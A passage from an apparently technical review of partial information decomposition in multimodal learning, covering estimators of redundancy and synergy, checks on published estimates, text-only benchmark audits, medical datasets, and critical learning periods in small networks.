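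| 2 | Gaussian without flows | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 256 | Truth | 7.85 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 256 | Flow-PID | 3.79 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 256 | Gaussian without flows | 1.94 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.10 |

Without flows, the method identifies the wrong part as the largest. Flow-PID ranks the parts correctly but finds only 71% of the total information with 2 dimensions and 48% with 256. Zhao and colleagues warn that its accuracy depends on how well the flows are trained, and that errors can grow when the features are complex or there is little data.

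The proof also assumes continuous variables. A yes-or-no answer has only two values, and no invertible function can turn two values into a bell curve, so Flow-PID is not guaranteed to preserve the split in classification tasks. Its results on the artificial labels were still closer to the stated true values than BATCH's in the four cases above. In a mixed case with a stated 0.22 bits each of redundancy and synergy, it found 0.10 bits of redundancy and 0.08 bits of synergy.

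Flows don't solve the problem with XOR either. In XOR, each source by itself is independent of the answer and stays independent however we recode the two sources separately, so a Gaussian formula for the total information still gives zero.

### Splits for single examples

CVX, BATCH and Flow-PID produce one split for a whole dataset. Yang and colleagues wanted to know which examples involve synergy, so they developed LSMI, which gives a split for each example.

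The estimate starts from the information that a source x provides about the answer y in one particular case, i(x;y) = log2 [p(y|x)/p(y)]. This is negative when the source makes the correct answer less likely. In the task of telling whether a person is speaking, for example, seeing moving lips lowers the probability of "no" from 75% to 50%. If the soundtrack is silent, the correct answer is "no", so the picture was misleading and provided log2(0.50/0.75) = −0.585 bits.

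Negative values are a problem for defining redundancy as the smaller of two amounts. Yang and colleagues therefore divide i(x;y) into two surprises, h(x) = −log2 p(x) and h(x|y) = −log2 p(x|y), and take the smaller value for each:

r = min[h(x1), h(x2)] − min[h(x1|y), h(x2|y)]

The other parts come from applying the usual equations to the single example. For the clip with moving lips and a silent soundtrack, r = 1 − 0.585 = 0.415 bits. The picture has −1 bit of unique information, the soundtrack has none, and the synergy is 1 bit. To apply this to real data, LSMI trains three classifiers, as BATCH does, and two models that estimate h(x1) and h(x2).

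This definition differs from Bertschinger's. Averaged over all clips of the person who may be speaking, redundancy is 0.561 bits, the information unique to each source is −0.25 bits and synergy is 0.75 bits. Under Bertschinger's definition, the values are 0.311, 0 and 0.5 bits.

For continuous inputs, the result depends on the units. Multiplying X1 by a large number raises both h(x1) and h(x1|y) by the same amount. X2 then has the smaller surprise in both terms, so r = i(x2;y) and X2 has no unique information. Multiplying X1 by a tiny number instead leaves X1 with no unique information. Storing pixel brightness as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 adds about 8 bits per pixel to both of the image's surprises, so it could change the split without changing the images.

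Yang and colleagues' tests don't rule this problem out. LSMI gave 0.310 bits of redundancy for the OR gate with added noise, which matches the Bertschinger value. But each source gives 0.311 bits about the answer in this test, so the result is about the same whichever source has the smaller surprise.

### Estimating the split during training

Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, build the estimate into a network that predicts a continuous target. Their method, PIDReg, converts each modality into a vector of features and penalises features that are not approximately Gaussian. It then uses Venkatesh and colleagues' method to calculate the split, and combines the features as

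Z = w1·Z1 + w2·Z2 + w3·(Z1 ⊙ Z2)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The weight w3 is the share of synergy in the total. The weights w1 and w2 are the shares of unique information, and a coin toss during training decides which of them also receives the redundancy.

This split describes learned features rather than the original inputs. The encoders can discard information, and another penalty pushes each one to capture mainly what is unique to its modality. On artificial data, the estimated ratio of synergy to redundancy rose and fell with the true weights, but this test checked relative strengths rather than exact amounts.

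Some of the estimates for real data can't be right. For predicting sentiment from sound and video in the CMU-MOSI dataset, Ma and Yu report a redundancy of 9.15. If all the variables were Gaussian, either modality alone could then predict the target with a correlation above 0.99999. But the network's predictions on test data had a correlation of only 0.149, which corresponds to about 0.016 bits. Fitting random variation in the training data, as in the example with 100 unrelated features, could produce such a gap.

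### The same data in different coordinates

Even a perfect estimator gives a different split if we describe the same data with a different pair of sources. Liang and colleagues show this with two clouds of points on opposite sides of a plane's origin. The task is to say which cloud a point belongs to, and the sources are the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates.

If the clouds lie to the left and right of the origin, only the horizontal coordinate is useful, so all the information is unique to it. If we rotate the clouds by 45 degrees, both coordinates have the same relation to the answer, so neither has unique information. Redundancy and synergy are then at their highest. The total information doesn't change, because the clouds are just as easy to tell apart.

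We can also describe each point by its angle and its distance from the origin. With ordinary polar coordinates, virtually all the information is unique to the angle. Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the angle specifies only a line through the origin, and a positive or negative distance gives the point's position on that line. The angle alone then gives no information about the answer. If the clouds lie above and below the origin, almost all the information is unique to the distance.

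In the XOR task with a photograph and a random caption, suppose we replace the caption with a note that reads "same as the photograph" or "different". The photograph and the note together contain the same facts as before, but the bit of synergy is now unique information in the note.

This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' proof because the proof covers recoding each source separately, while the note and the polar coordinates each mix both original sources. Researchers therefore have to state exactly which variables they used as sources, especially if those variables come from inside a network that has already mixed its inputs.

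### Does the total exceed the entropy of the answer?

One check on any study needs only addition. Inputs can't remove more uncertainty about an answer than there was to begin with, so

R + U1 + U2 + S = I(X1,X2;Y) ≤ H(Y)

For k possible answers, H(Y) is at most log2 k, which is 1 bit for yes-or-no questions and 2 bits for questions with four options. If 90% of the answers to yes-or-no questions are "yes", H(Y) is only 0.469 bits. Some researchers use natural logarithms and report nats instead of bits, so their limits for two and four options are 0.693 and 1.386. When the target is a model's own answer, H(Y) is the entropy of the model's answers over the whole dataset.

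Several published results exceed the limit. Liang and colleagues say they kept only yes-or-no questions from VQA 2.0 and from CLEVR, another set of questions about images. But their CVX estimates total 6.58 and 6.19 bits, so either the calculation included other answers or it contains an error. Their BATCH estimates total 0.49 and 0.06 bits, which are possible. Zhao and colleagues' total for yes-or-no questions from VQA 2.0 is 1.24. They also studied whether clips are humorous or sarcastic, using three pairs of modalities for each task, and five of those six totals are above 1, the highest being 1.88.

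The Gaussian formula can cause such errors because its result grows without bound as the correlation between a source and the target approaches 1.

Zhao and colleagues consider their higher totals an advantage over BATCH, because models often reach more than 75% accuracy on datasets where BATCH's total is less than 0.5 bits. But 75% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task requires only 0.19 bits, so a total below 0.5 bits isn't necessarily too low.

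### Do the single-source predictions fit together?

The other check concerns the predictions from each source alone. They must come from the same joint distribution as the predictions from both sources:

p(y|x1) = Σ p(x2|x1) p(y|x1,x2)

The sum runs over the values of X2. In words, the prediction from a photograph alone must be the average of the predictions from that photograph with each caption, weighted by how often that caption accompanies the photograph.

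Classifiers trained on the same labelled examples usually come close to meeting this condition. But training them takes extra work, so a researcher studying an existing model may prefer a masked run, in which they replace one modality with noise and record the model's answer. The model's response to noise can be very different from its average response to real inputs.

Suppose a network correctly judges whether a photograph of a cat or dog matches a caption naming one of the two animals, with all four combinations equally common. As with XOR, the probability of a match is 50% given any photograph alone or any caption alone. The two inputs together provide 1 bit of information about the answer, all of it synergistic.

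Now suppose we replace the caption with noise. The noise doesn't match any photograph, so the network gives "match" a probability of only 10%. When we replace the photograph instead, it gives 60%. No joint distribution can have both properties, because the overall probability of "match" would have to be both 10% and 60%. In BATCH, the rows of the table for "match" would have to add up to 0.1 and the columns to 0.6. Sinkhorn's algorithm would keep changing the table back and forth, and the result would depend on when it stopped.

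A quick test is to average each set of single-source predictions over the dataset. Both averages should equal the average of the full model's predictions. But masked runs can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose that when the caption is noise, the network always answers "match" for a photograph of a dog and "no match" for a cat, and that when the photograph is noise, it gives each answer 50%. All the averages are then 50%, but the estimated split is 1 bit unique to the photograph, nothing unique to the caption and no synergy, although the network needs both inputs to answer every real example.

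A safer method is to run the model on complete inputs, record its answer probabilities, and train a separate classifier on each source to predict those probabilities. If each photograph appears with several captions, we can also average the model's predictions over those captions.

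## Do common tasks require inputs to be combined?

Processing inputs separately is a flaw in a network only if its task requires combining them. Some common tasks do require this, especially sets of image questions that were balanced for this purpose. But models can answer many other benchmark questions from the text alone, and in some medical datasets one kind of record contains most of the information.

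### Decomposing the correct answers

Liang and colleagues decomposed the information that pairs of inputs give about the correct labels in existing datasets. The table shows seven of these datasets, with amounts in bits. The first three rows come from CVX, which groups inputs into clusters, and the other four come from BATCH, which trains neural networks.

| Dataset | Task | R | U1 | U2 | S | Share of synergy |
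|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | Answer a question about a photograph | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 | 4.92 | 75% |
| CLEVR | Answer a question about a computer-generated scene | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0 | 5.16 | 83% |
| AV-MNIST | Name a digit from an image and a recording | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 7% |
| MOSEI | Rate the sentiment of opinion videos | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 5% |
| UR-FUNNY | Detect humour in talks | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 50% |
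| MUStARD | Detect sarcasm in TV comedies | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 65% |
| MIMIC | Predict outcomes from hospital records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.01 | 4% |

In AV-MNIST, 82% of the information is unique to the image, which is surprising because the image and the recording identify the same digit and should share a lot of information. CVX may have counted some of that shared information as unique to the image, which it does when the recordings don't form clear clusters. In MIMIC, about three quarters of the information is unique to one of the two kinds of record, and models that use only that kind do well.

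Sarcasm often involves a clash between words and delivery, so high synergy is plausible. The 0.30 bits for MUStARD is an average over three pairs of modalities: 0.37 for text and sound, 0.34 for text and video, and 0.20 for video and sound. But this synergy doesn't prove that the task needs an interaction. In Liang and colleagues' own results, a model that averages two separate predictions reached 67% accuracy over the same three pairs. A multimodal transformer reached 65%, and two models that multiply features reached 60% and 61%. The dataset has only 690 clips, so these differences may be partly chance, but they don't suggest that interactions help.

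The shares for VQA 2.0 and CLEVR are uncertain, because CVX's totals are impossibly high for the yes-or-no questions that Liang and colleagues say they used. Synergy is also the largest part in both datasets under BATCH, but its share is only 33% for VQA 2.0 and 50% for CLEVR. BATCH's total for CLEVR is 0.06 bits, so its classifiers had learned almost nothing about the answers.

### Why balanced questions need both inputs

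The design of VQA 2.0 is a better reason to expect synergy than these estimates are. The dataset pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. For example, "Is the dog asleep?" might come with one photograph of a sleeping dog and one of a dog that is awake, so the question alone doesn't help anyone choose between "yes" and "no".

The photograph alone can still help. Suppose every photograph shows a dog and a cat, each independently asleep half the time, and the question asks whether one of them, chosen at random, is asleep. Someone who sees only the photograph knows the answer when both animals are asleep or both are awake, which is half the time. Otherwise, the answer depends on the question, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The photograph alone therefore gives 0.5 bits about the answer, the question alone gives 0 bits, and both together give 1 bit. There can't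 be any redundancy because the question alone gives no information, so 0.5 bits are unique to the photograph and 0.5 bits are synergistic.

With ten animals instead of two, the photograph alone gives only 0.08 bits, and synergy rises to 0.92 bits. People can also ask many different questions about a real photograph, so most of the information should be synergistic, with some unique to the image and none unique to the question. CVX found this pattern in both datasets.

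These questions also require an interaction. If the dog is asleep and the cat is awake, the two questions have opposite answers, and both answers switch if the animals swap states. As in XOR, no additive score can produce this pattern.

### Do people agree with the estimates?

Nobody knows the true amounts of redundant, unique and synergistic information in real data, so Liang and colleagues compared their estimates with human judgement. Three annotators saw both inputs and the correct label, and rated redundancy, synergy and each modality's unique information from 0 to 5. They rated 50 examples per dataset according to the main paper, but 10 according to its appendix.

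Liang and colleagues then rescaled the ratings so that their sum equalled the estimated total in bits. For VQA 2.0, the annotators gave positive ratings only to synergy, so it was assigned the entire total of 6.58 bits. Because of this rescaling, the comparison can test the proportions of a split but not its total.

Liang and colleagues report that people and estimators agreed on which type of information was largest in four of six datasets. The match is clear for VQA 2.0 and CLEVR but narrow for AV-MNIST, where the rescaled ratings are 0.61 bits unique to the image and 0.57 bits of redundancy. The fourth, MOSEI, doesn't match in the published table, because people rated redundancy highest and BATCH estimated unique information as the highest. For MUStARD, people gave almost equal ratings to unique information in the language (0.17) and synergy (0.16), whereas BATCH estimated 0.01 and 0.30,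 respectively.

Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was between 0.68 and 0.72 for the four ratings, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no more than chance. But within the humour and sarcasm datasets, alpha was slightly negative for both synergy and unique information in the language. Annotators couldn't agree whether a joke was in the words alone or also needed the video. The overall values are probably high because the datasets differ in obvious ways, as questions about images do from clips of comedies.

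A follow-up study, *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), compared direct ratings with two less abstract methods. In one, separate annotators predicted the label from the first modality, the second modality or both. In the other, an annotator predicted the label from one modality, then saw the remaining modality and could change the answer. Each method used 50 examples from each of five datasets.

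Agreement on the direct ratings was only 0.43 to 0.54 this time. One annotator consistently rated the information in VQA 2.0 and CLEVR as unique to the image, while the other two chose synergy. Both views make some sense, since the image contains the facts and the question determines which of them matter. For predictions made with both modalities, agreement was about 0.7. On the two question-answering sets, annotators had very little confidence in predictions made with a single modality (as low as 0.33 out of 5) and complete confidence in those made with both.

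Liang and colleagues then calculated a PID, with the two single-modality predictions as sources and the prediction from both modalities as the target. Synergy was by far the largest part for VQA 2.0 and CLEVR. The exact amounts are unreliable because annotators could write any answer, and many pairs of answers probably occurred only once among so few examples. For sarcasm, with separate annotators, unique information in the language (0.36 bits) was slightly higher than synergy (0.32 bits). People's judgements therefore support BATCH's finding of synergy in sarcasm, but not its finding that the words alone contribute almost nothing.

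### What can models answer from the text alone?

A simpler test is to remove the images from a benchmark and see how many questions a model still gets right. If the text is enough, the task doesn't require the model to combine text and image, whether the image contains the same information as the text or nothing relevant.

The 2024 paper that introduced the MMStar benchmark showed that language models scored far above chance on popular multimodal benchmarks without seeing any images. MMStar was built by removing candidate questions that language models could answer without the images, then selecting 1,500 four-option questions by hand. More recent audits show that the problem remains in other benchmarks. The table combines results from Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, and Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*.

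| Benchmark | Source | Model | Score without images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | Yuan and colleagues | Average of five models | 66.7% | 25% |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o | 52.3% | About 25% |
| MMMU | Yuan and colleagues | Average of five models | 51.2% | About 25% |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o | 46.6% | 25% |
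| CV-Bench (objects and space) | Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| MMStar | Brown and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 24.2% | 25% |

Yuan and colleagues tested 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and removed the 40.7% that the five models answered too well without images. The limit was an average accuracy of 80% for yes-or-no questions and 50% for others. Some questions will have been removed because of lucky guesses. If five models each independently picked a random answer and stuck to it, at least three would be right on about 10% of four-option questions.

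Without images, the newest models can do even better than earlier ones. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. Audits that ask for a guess may therefore underestimate what a model can get from the text.

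These percentages include correct guesses, however. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with images and 50% without. It has kept 62.5% of its accuracy, but only by guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting chance from both scores before dividing:

(score without image − chance) / (score with image − chance)

In this example, the result is 0%. For four-option questions with the same two scores, it would be 25/55, or 45%.

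A score at chance doesn't prove that the text is uninformative either, because a model may not have learned to use it. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four fifths of a benchmark, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every question. Training raised its score from 24.2 to 29.5 on MMStar, and from 25.5 to 39.1 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos. VSI-Bench has patterns that a model can learn without the videos. For instance, more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Training didn't help on MMMU, so GPT-4o's success there probably comes from knowledge it already had.

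In an extreme example from medicine, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, without any images. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Even MMStar contains questions where images make no difference. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three small models with and without images. On 20.2% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was the same either way. To see how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the no-image results across questions and got 17.0%. The excess of 3.2 percentage points is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), and it was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where a model's knowledge might replace the image.

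But few of these 303 questions were easy without the image. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of them, and all three were right without the image on only 26. One model, gpt-5-nano, gave no usable answer to 67.5% of the questions without the image, so a model more willing to guess could have changed the result.

### Which benchmarks need both the image and the question?

Testing a model without images can't show whether it needs the question, so in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) shuffled the images, the questions or both on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They combined the answers of three Cambrian-1 models by majority vote.

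Only four of the benchmarks, MME, POPE, COCO and V*, mainly needed both inputs. POPE and MME pair the same images with both "yes" and "no" questions, so neither input alone provides much information about the answer. If each input alone provides none, all the information is synergistic, and a model must compute an interaction between the inputs to use it.

The models scored 35 points above chance on AI2D, 26 on GQA and 11 on MMMU when given the right question but the wrong image. They scored 41 points above chance on MMBench when given the right image but the wrong question. Madaan and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove shortcuts in the text have often created shortcuts in the images.

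This second kind of shortcut can still require a model to combine image and text, because in Madaan and colleagues' examples the model still receives the answer options. Suppose the options are "beach", "forest", "office" and "kitchen", and the photograph shows one of these places. A model can pick the right option without the question, but it has to match the photograph with the list. If the options are in random order and the answer is a letter from A to D, neither the photograph nor the list alone gives any information about the letter. Together they give 2 bits, all synergistic. The MMBench result therefore shows that models often don't need the question, but not that they can answer from the image alone.

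Averages can also hide differences within a benchmark. On COCO, the text alone gave little advantage overall but was quite useful for questions about objects' relative positions. When a dataset mixes questions like this, a model may do best by using both separate and joint information. *Jointly Modeling Inter- & Intra-Modality Dependencies for Multi-modal Learning* (2024) tested such a model on VQA-VS, a benchmark of questions about images, with test sets that differ from the training data. On those test sets, its accuracy was 5.9% higher, in relative terms, than with a model designed only for joint information, and 19.4% higher than with separate information alone.

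Even benchmarks that need both inputs may need only a rough match between them. POPE, for example, asks whether an object is in an image. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that seven models fell to near chance on POPE without images. But with only the object blacked out, the models still answered "yes" in 67% to 94% of cases. The outline and the rest of the scene were often enough, as when a baseball field suggests a glove.

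### Medical data

Knowing which inputs a medical task requires could save the cost of unnecessary tests. Liang and colleagues applied CVX to two cancers, with tissue images and genetic data as sources and survival time as the target. For lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, the largest part was information unique to the genetic data, at 0.06 bits, while synergy was 0.02 bits. For pancreatic cancer, synergy was the largest part, at 0.15 bits.

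Earlier survival models fit this pattern. They were scored by the concordance index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance). Adding tissue images to genetic data raised the index only from 0.792 to 0.808 for glioma, but from 0.593 to 0.653 for pancreatic cancer. However, an additive model could produce similar gains. With so few patients (479 for glioma and 209 for pancreatic cancer), sampling error alone could also create apparent synergy of about 0.02 and 0.05 bits, respectively.

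A broader test had mixed results. In *Evaluating an information theoretic approach for selecting multimodal data fusion methods*, Ding, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied seven pairs of modalities from patients with lung cancer, prostate cancer or glioblastoma (a brain cancer). They checked whether PID values were consistent with the performance of different methods for combining the data. Consistency was 100% for one pair, between 66% and 89% for three, and 0% for the other three. Ding and colleagues conclude that the estimates aren't yet accurate enough to be a reliable guide, and recommend reporting their uncertainty and choosing the estimator's settings more carefully.

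Medical datasets also often have inputs missing for non-random reasons. For instance, doctors take a biopsy after an abnormal mammogram, so patients with both results are not typical of everyone screened. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) shows that analysing only cases with every input can distort a PID.

The task of telling whether a person in a clip is speaking shows how this happens. The answer is "yes" if the lips move and there is speech. Suppose we have every picture, but the soundtrack and answer are missing for 80% of clips with still lips and 20% of clips with moving lips. The lips then move in 80% of the complete clips, so the answer depends mostly on the soundtrack:

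| Clips used | R | Unique to picture | Unique to soundtrack | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complete clips only | 0.171 | 0 | 0.439 | 0.361 |

Choi and colleagues simulated AND with 10,000 examples, half of them incomplete, and found almost the same distortion, with 0.44 bits of unique information. Their table assigns this information to the source that is always available, which seems to be a mistake, because the other source predicted the answer much better in their complete cases.

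Choi and colleagues' correction weights each complete example by the inverse of its probability of being complete. Clips with still lips get a weight of 5 and clips with moving lips get 1.25, which restores the original balance. They apply the weights both when training the classifiers and when calculating the split. In their simulation, this reduced the inflated unique part from 0.44 to 0.03 bits and raised synergy from 0.36 to 0.45 bits, close to the values for the full data.

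The method requires that the recorded data explain why other data are missing, and that every kind of patient has some chance of a complete record. If doctors order a scan because of something they noticed but didn't write down, the weights can't fully correct for it.

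## When do small trained networks integrate two sources?

Researchers have to estimate how much each input contributes in an existing benchmark, but in smaller experiments they can control this, for example by cutting an image in half or making the label the XOR of two bits. They can then disturb one source or change the network's design and see whether the trained network still uses both.

### A temporary fault with lasting effects

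A kitten that grows up with one eye covered can permanently lose the sight in that eye. Biologists call the stage of early life when this can happen a critical learning period. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) looked for the same effect in networks with two input sources.

They split small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into left and right halves and gave each half its own pathway, built from the early layers of ResNet-18, an image network. The network added the two pathways' outputs and processed the sum in shared layers. The two halves are equally informative on average, so any imbalance in the trained network must come from how it was trained.

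Kleinman and colleagues blurred the right half of each image for the first part of training by shrinking the image from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained with sharp images for another 180 epochs, or passes through the data. Longer periods of blur led to lower final accuracy. After a long enough blur, the units in the last hidden layer responded almost only to the left half. Accuracy fell much less sharply than the response to the right half, because the left half is often enough to recognise the object. The blur did more harm in deeper networks.

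In a second experiment both halves were sharp, but at first they came from different photographs. The network had separate outputs for the left half, the right half and the whole, and during this phase only the outputs for single halves were trained, which favours units that specialise in one half. After a long first phase, the units remained specialised even when both halves came from the same photograph, and accuracy was again lower.

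The largest loss occurred in a transformer that classified actions from two frames of a video. Kleinman and colleagues trained it for 120 epochs, and for 20 of these they took the two frames from unrelated videos. Final accuracy fell by up to 20%, depending on when those 20 epochs occurred. They conclude that the network had lost the ability to extract motion, which is visible only in both frames together. However, the label during those epochs described one of the two frames, chosen at random, so confusing labels may also have contributed to the loss. A network that first learned to reconstruct hidden parts of the frames was much less sensitive to the unrelated frames.

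*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) replicated the older single-source experiment that inspired this work. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than in the original, but the pattern was the same. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) reports that balancing what a network learns from each of several modalities early in training considerably improves performance. Neither result shows whether a network loses the ability to compute interactions.

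### Which sources does a unit respond to?

To find out which half a unit responds to, Kleinman and colleagues hold one source fixed and vary the other. If f(a,b) is the unit's output for inputs a and b, its source variance for the first source is

SV(A,b) = Var[f(A,b)]

where A varies over the dataset and b stays the same. SV(B,a) is the equivalent for the second source. The relative source variance compares the two:

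RSV(a,b) = [SV(A,b) − SV(B,a)] / [SV(A,b) + SV(B,a)]

It is 1 for a unit that responds only to the first source, −1 for one that responds only to the second, and 0 for one that responds equally to both.

An RSV of 0 shows that a unit responds to both sources, but not whether it adds or multiplies them. Suppose each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability. If we hold X2 at 1, a unit that computes X1 + X2 outputs 0 or 2, and a unit that computes X1·X2 outputs −1 or 1. Both outputs have a variance of 1. The same holds when we fix X1 instead, so both units have an RSV of 0.

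Values of 1 and −1 can be more conclusive. Kleinman and colleagues measured the last hidden layer, and the network's scores are weighted sums of that layer's units. If every unit responds to only one source, the scores are additive, with no interaction between the sources. Kleinman and colleagues also say that such units rule out synergistic information, but that doesn't follow under PID, because adding up a warning light and a siren gives one bit of synergy.

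They also pool the values for all units and all pairs of inputs in one histogram, which can be misleading. A unit that computes the AND of two bits has an RSV of 0 for the pair (1,1). For (1,0), only changing the second input has an effect, so the RSV is −1, and for (0,1) it is 1. A histogram with peaks at both ends could therefore come partly from units that need both sources. Plotting each unit separately would help, because an additive unit has the same RSV for every pair, so a unit whose RSV varies between pairs must compute an interaction.

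### Why depth matters

Kleinman and colleagues explain these effects with linear networks, which only multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. A shallow network computes y = Wx, and a deep one computes y = W2W1x. Both can represent the same functions but learn them differently.

Suppose an output has a correlation strength of 3 with one source and 1 with another. In the shallow network, each weight approaches its final value independently and gets halfway after 0.69 units of time. In the deep network, the two weights grow together as a single pattern with a strength of √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, and stronger patterns grow faster. If the pattern starts at 0.01, it gets halfway after 0.91 units. Without the first source, the pattern's strength is 1, and the second source's weight takes 2.30 units to get halfway. Removing the first source therefore slows learning from the second, which can't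 happen in the shallow network.

The harm in this example is temporary because a deep linear network eventually reaches the best solution. Kleinman and colleagues argue, however, that ordinary non-linear networks can get stuck with what they learned first.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, a follow-up by Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), does report lasting changes. Two linear pathways, A and B, receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs. The pathways compete because once one has learned a feature, no error is left for the other to correct. The table applies the paper's equations to a feature with a total strength of 10. Both pathways start at 0.01, and B can't learn until A has reached 1.

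| Layers in each pathway | Final strength in A | Final strength in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

With one layer, both pathways grow by the same amount once B can learn, so A keeps only a small lead. With two layers, each pathway grows in proportion to its current strength, so A stays 100 times as strong as B. With three layers, the gap widens further.

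Simulations with four layers gave consistent results. If B was blocked for the first 150 epochs, A learned all the features. A block in the middle of training affected only the features that the network hadn't learned yet, and a late block had almost no effect. When Kleinman and colleagues also permanently removed one feature from A, B later learned that feature and no others. B could evidently still learn, but A had already learned the other features. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) similarly attributes these critical periods to winner-take-all dynamics.

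The network as a whole computed the same function in every case, so only the location of the features changed. A linear network's output is always a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't contain an interaction between them. These models can explain why a network neglects a source, but not why it fails to combine two sources that it does use.

### Do networks become more synergistic when they learn more tasks?

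Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured synergy between neurons. In most of their measurements, the sources were two neurons in one layer and the target was the whole next layer. They averaged over many pairs and divided by the mutual information to get the proportion that was synergistic. The networks had one or two hidden layers of ten neurons, and the simplest experiments gave similar results with twice as many.

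They defined redundancy by the "smaller of the two" rule and repeated the analysis with Williams and Beer's I_min. Both measures report synergy when the target only copies two independent bits, as in the example of the animal and its age. The measures can therefore report synergy between two neurons whose values the next layer only copies, so their agreement doesn't show that the next layer combines those values.

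The first networks learned either XOR or COPY, in which the answer is the first of two inputs. Some used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, here up to half of them. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. This makes sense because a network that may lose any neuron does better if others hold the same information.

After training, Proca and colleagues removed neurons one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic neurons first harmed performance more, especially for XOR. With dropout, COPY networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone, while XOR networks remained sensitive to removal. Proca and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, which the experiment doesn't distinguish. Synergistic neurons may hold more information together, the task may require that information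 to combine its inputs, or synergy may be more fragile, since losing one neuron also destroys what it encoded jointly with others.

One experiment used agents in a simulated 3D world to test how learning more tasks affects synergy. Walls and cardboard boxes around the agent stood for zeros and ones, and their XOR determined whether the reward was in front or behind. When agents moved on from two bits to three, which added a source, the share of synergy rose, even though they never fully mastered the new task. When the new tasks only required walking further to the reward, the agents learned them but synergy stayed the same, so learning more tasks was not enough to raise it.

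In the experiment closest to multimodal learning, Proca and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a series of inputs over time, on pairs of tasks. The two "modalities" were two groups of input numbers. Each task was to identify the stronger of two signals in one modality, and some tasks added distracting signals in the other. The networks learned the two tasks either one after the other or mixed together. With mixed training, synergy was higher when the tasks used different modalities than when they shared one. Training on such tasks one after the other led to forgetting, and both accuracy and synergy were lower.

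They take this as evidence that synergy supports the integration of modalities. But no task in this set requires the network to combine evidence from both modalities. With distractors, the network has to select the right modality for the task, which requires an interaction between the task and the inputs. Without distractors, only one modality is active at a time, and a network could add up the evidence from both. Synergy was higher for this pair of tasks too. The estimator also relies on a Gaussian formula, which can miss the kind of synergy found in XOR.

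### How many neurons must we read together?

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, ask how many neurons someone would need to read at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the correct label. They decompose the information in a layer, multiply each part by the smallest number of neurons that supplies it, and divide the sum by the total information. For two neurons, this representational complexity is

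C = (R + U1 + U2 + 2S) / I(X1,X2;Y) = 1 + S / I(X1,X2;Y)

Suppose four neurons encode four animals, and exactly one neuron is active for each animal. Then C = 1, because the active neuron identifies the animal. If the four neurons instead encode 16 animals as binary numbers, C rises to 1.67. Identifying the animal now requires all four neurons, but C is less than 4 because fewer neurons already narrow down the options.

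The values depend on the definition of redundancy. Ehrlich and colleagues use the shared-exclusions measure, which gives XOR of two bits only 0.415 bits of synergy, so C is 1.415. For XOR of two neurons with eight activation levels each, where the output depends only on whether each level is high or low, they report a C of 1.89. Under the Bertschinger definition, C would be 2 in both cases.

Twenty networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits. Three successive hidden layers had only five neurons each, because a full decomposition has 7,579 parts for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. Each neuron could take only eight values, which keeps the amounts of information finite and meaningful. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it stayed level or rose slightly for about ten epochs, then fell almost to 1.

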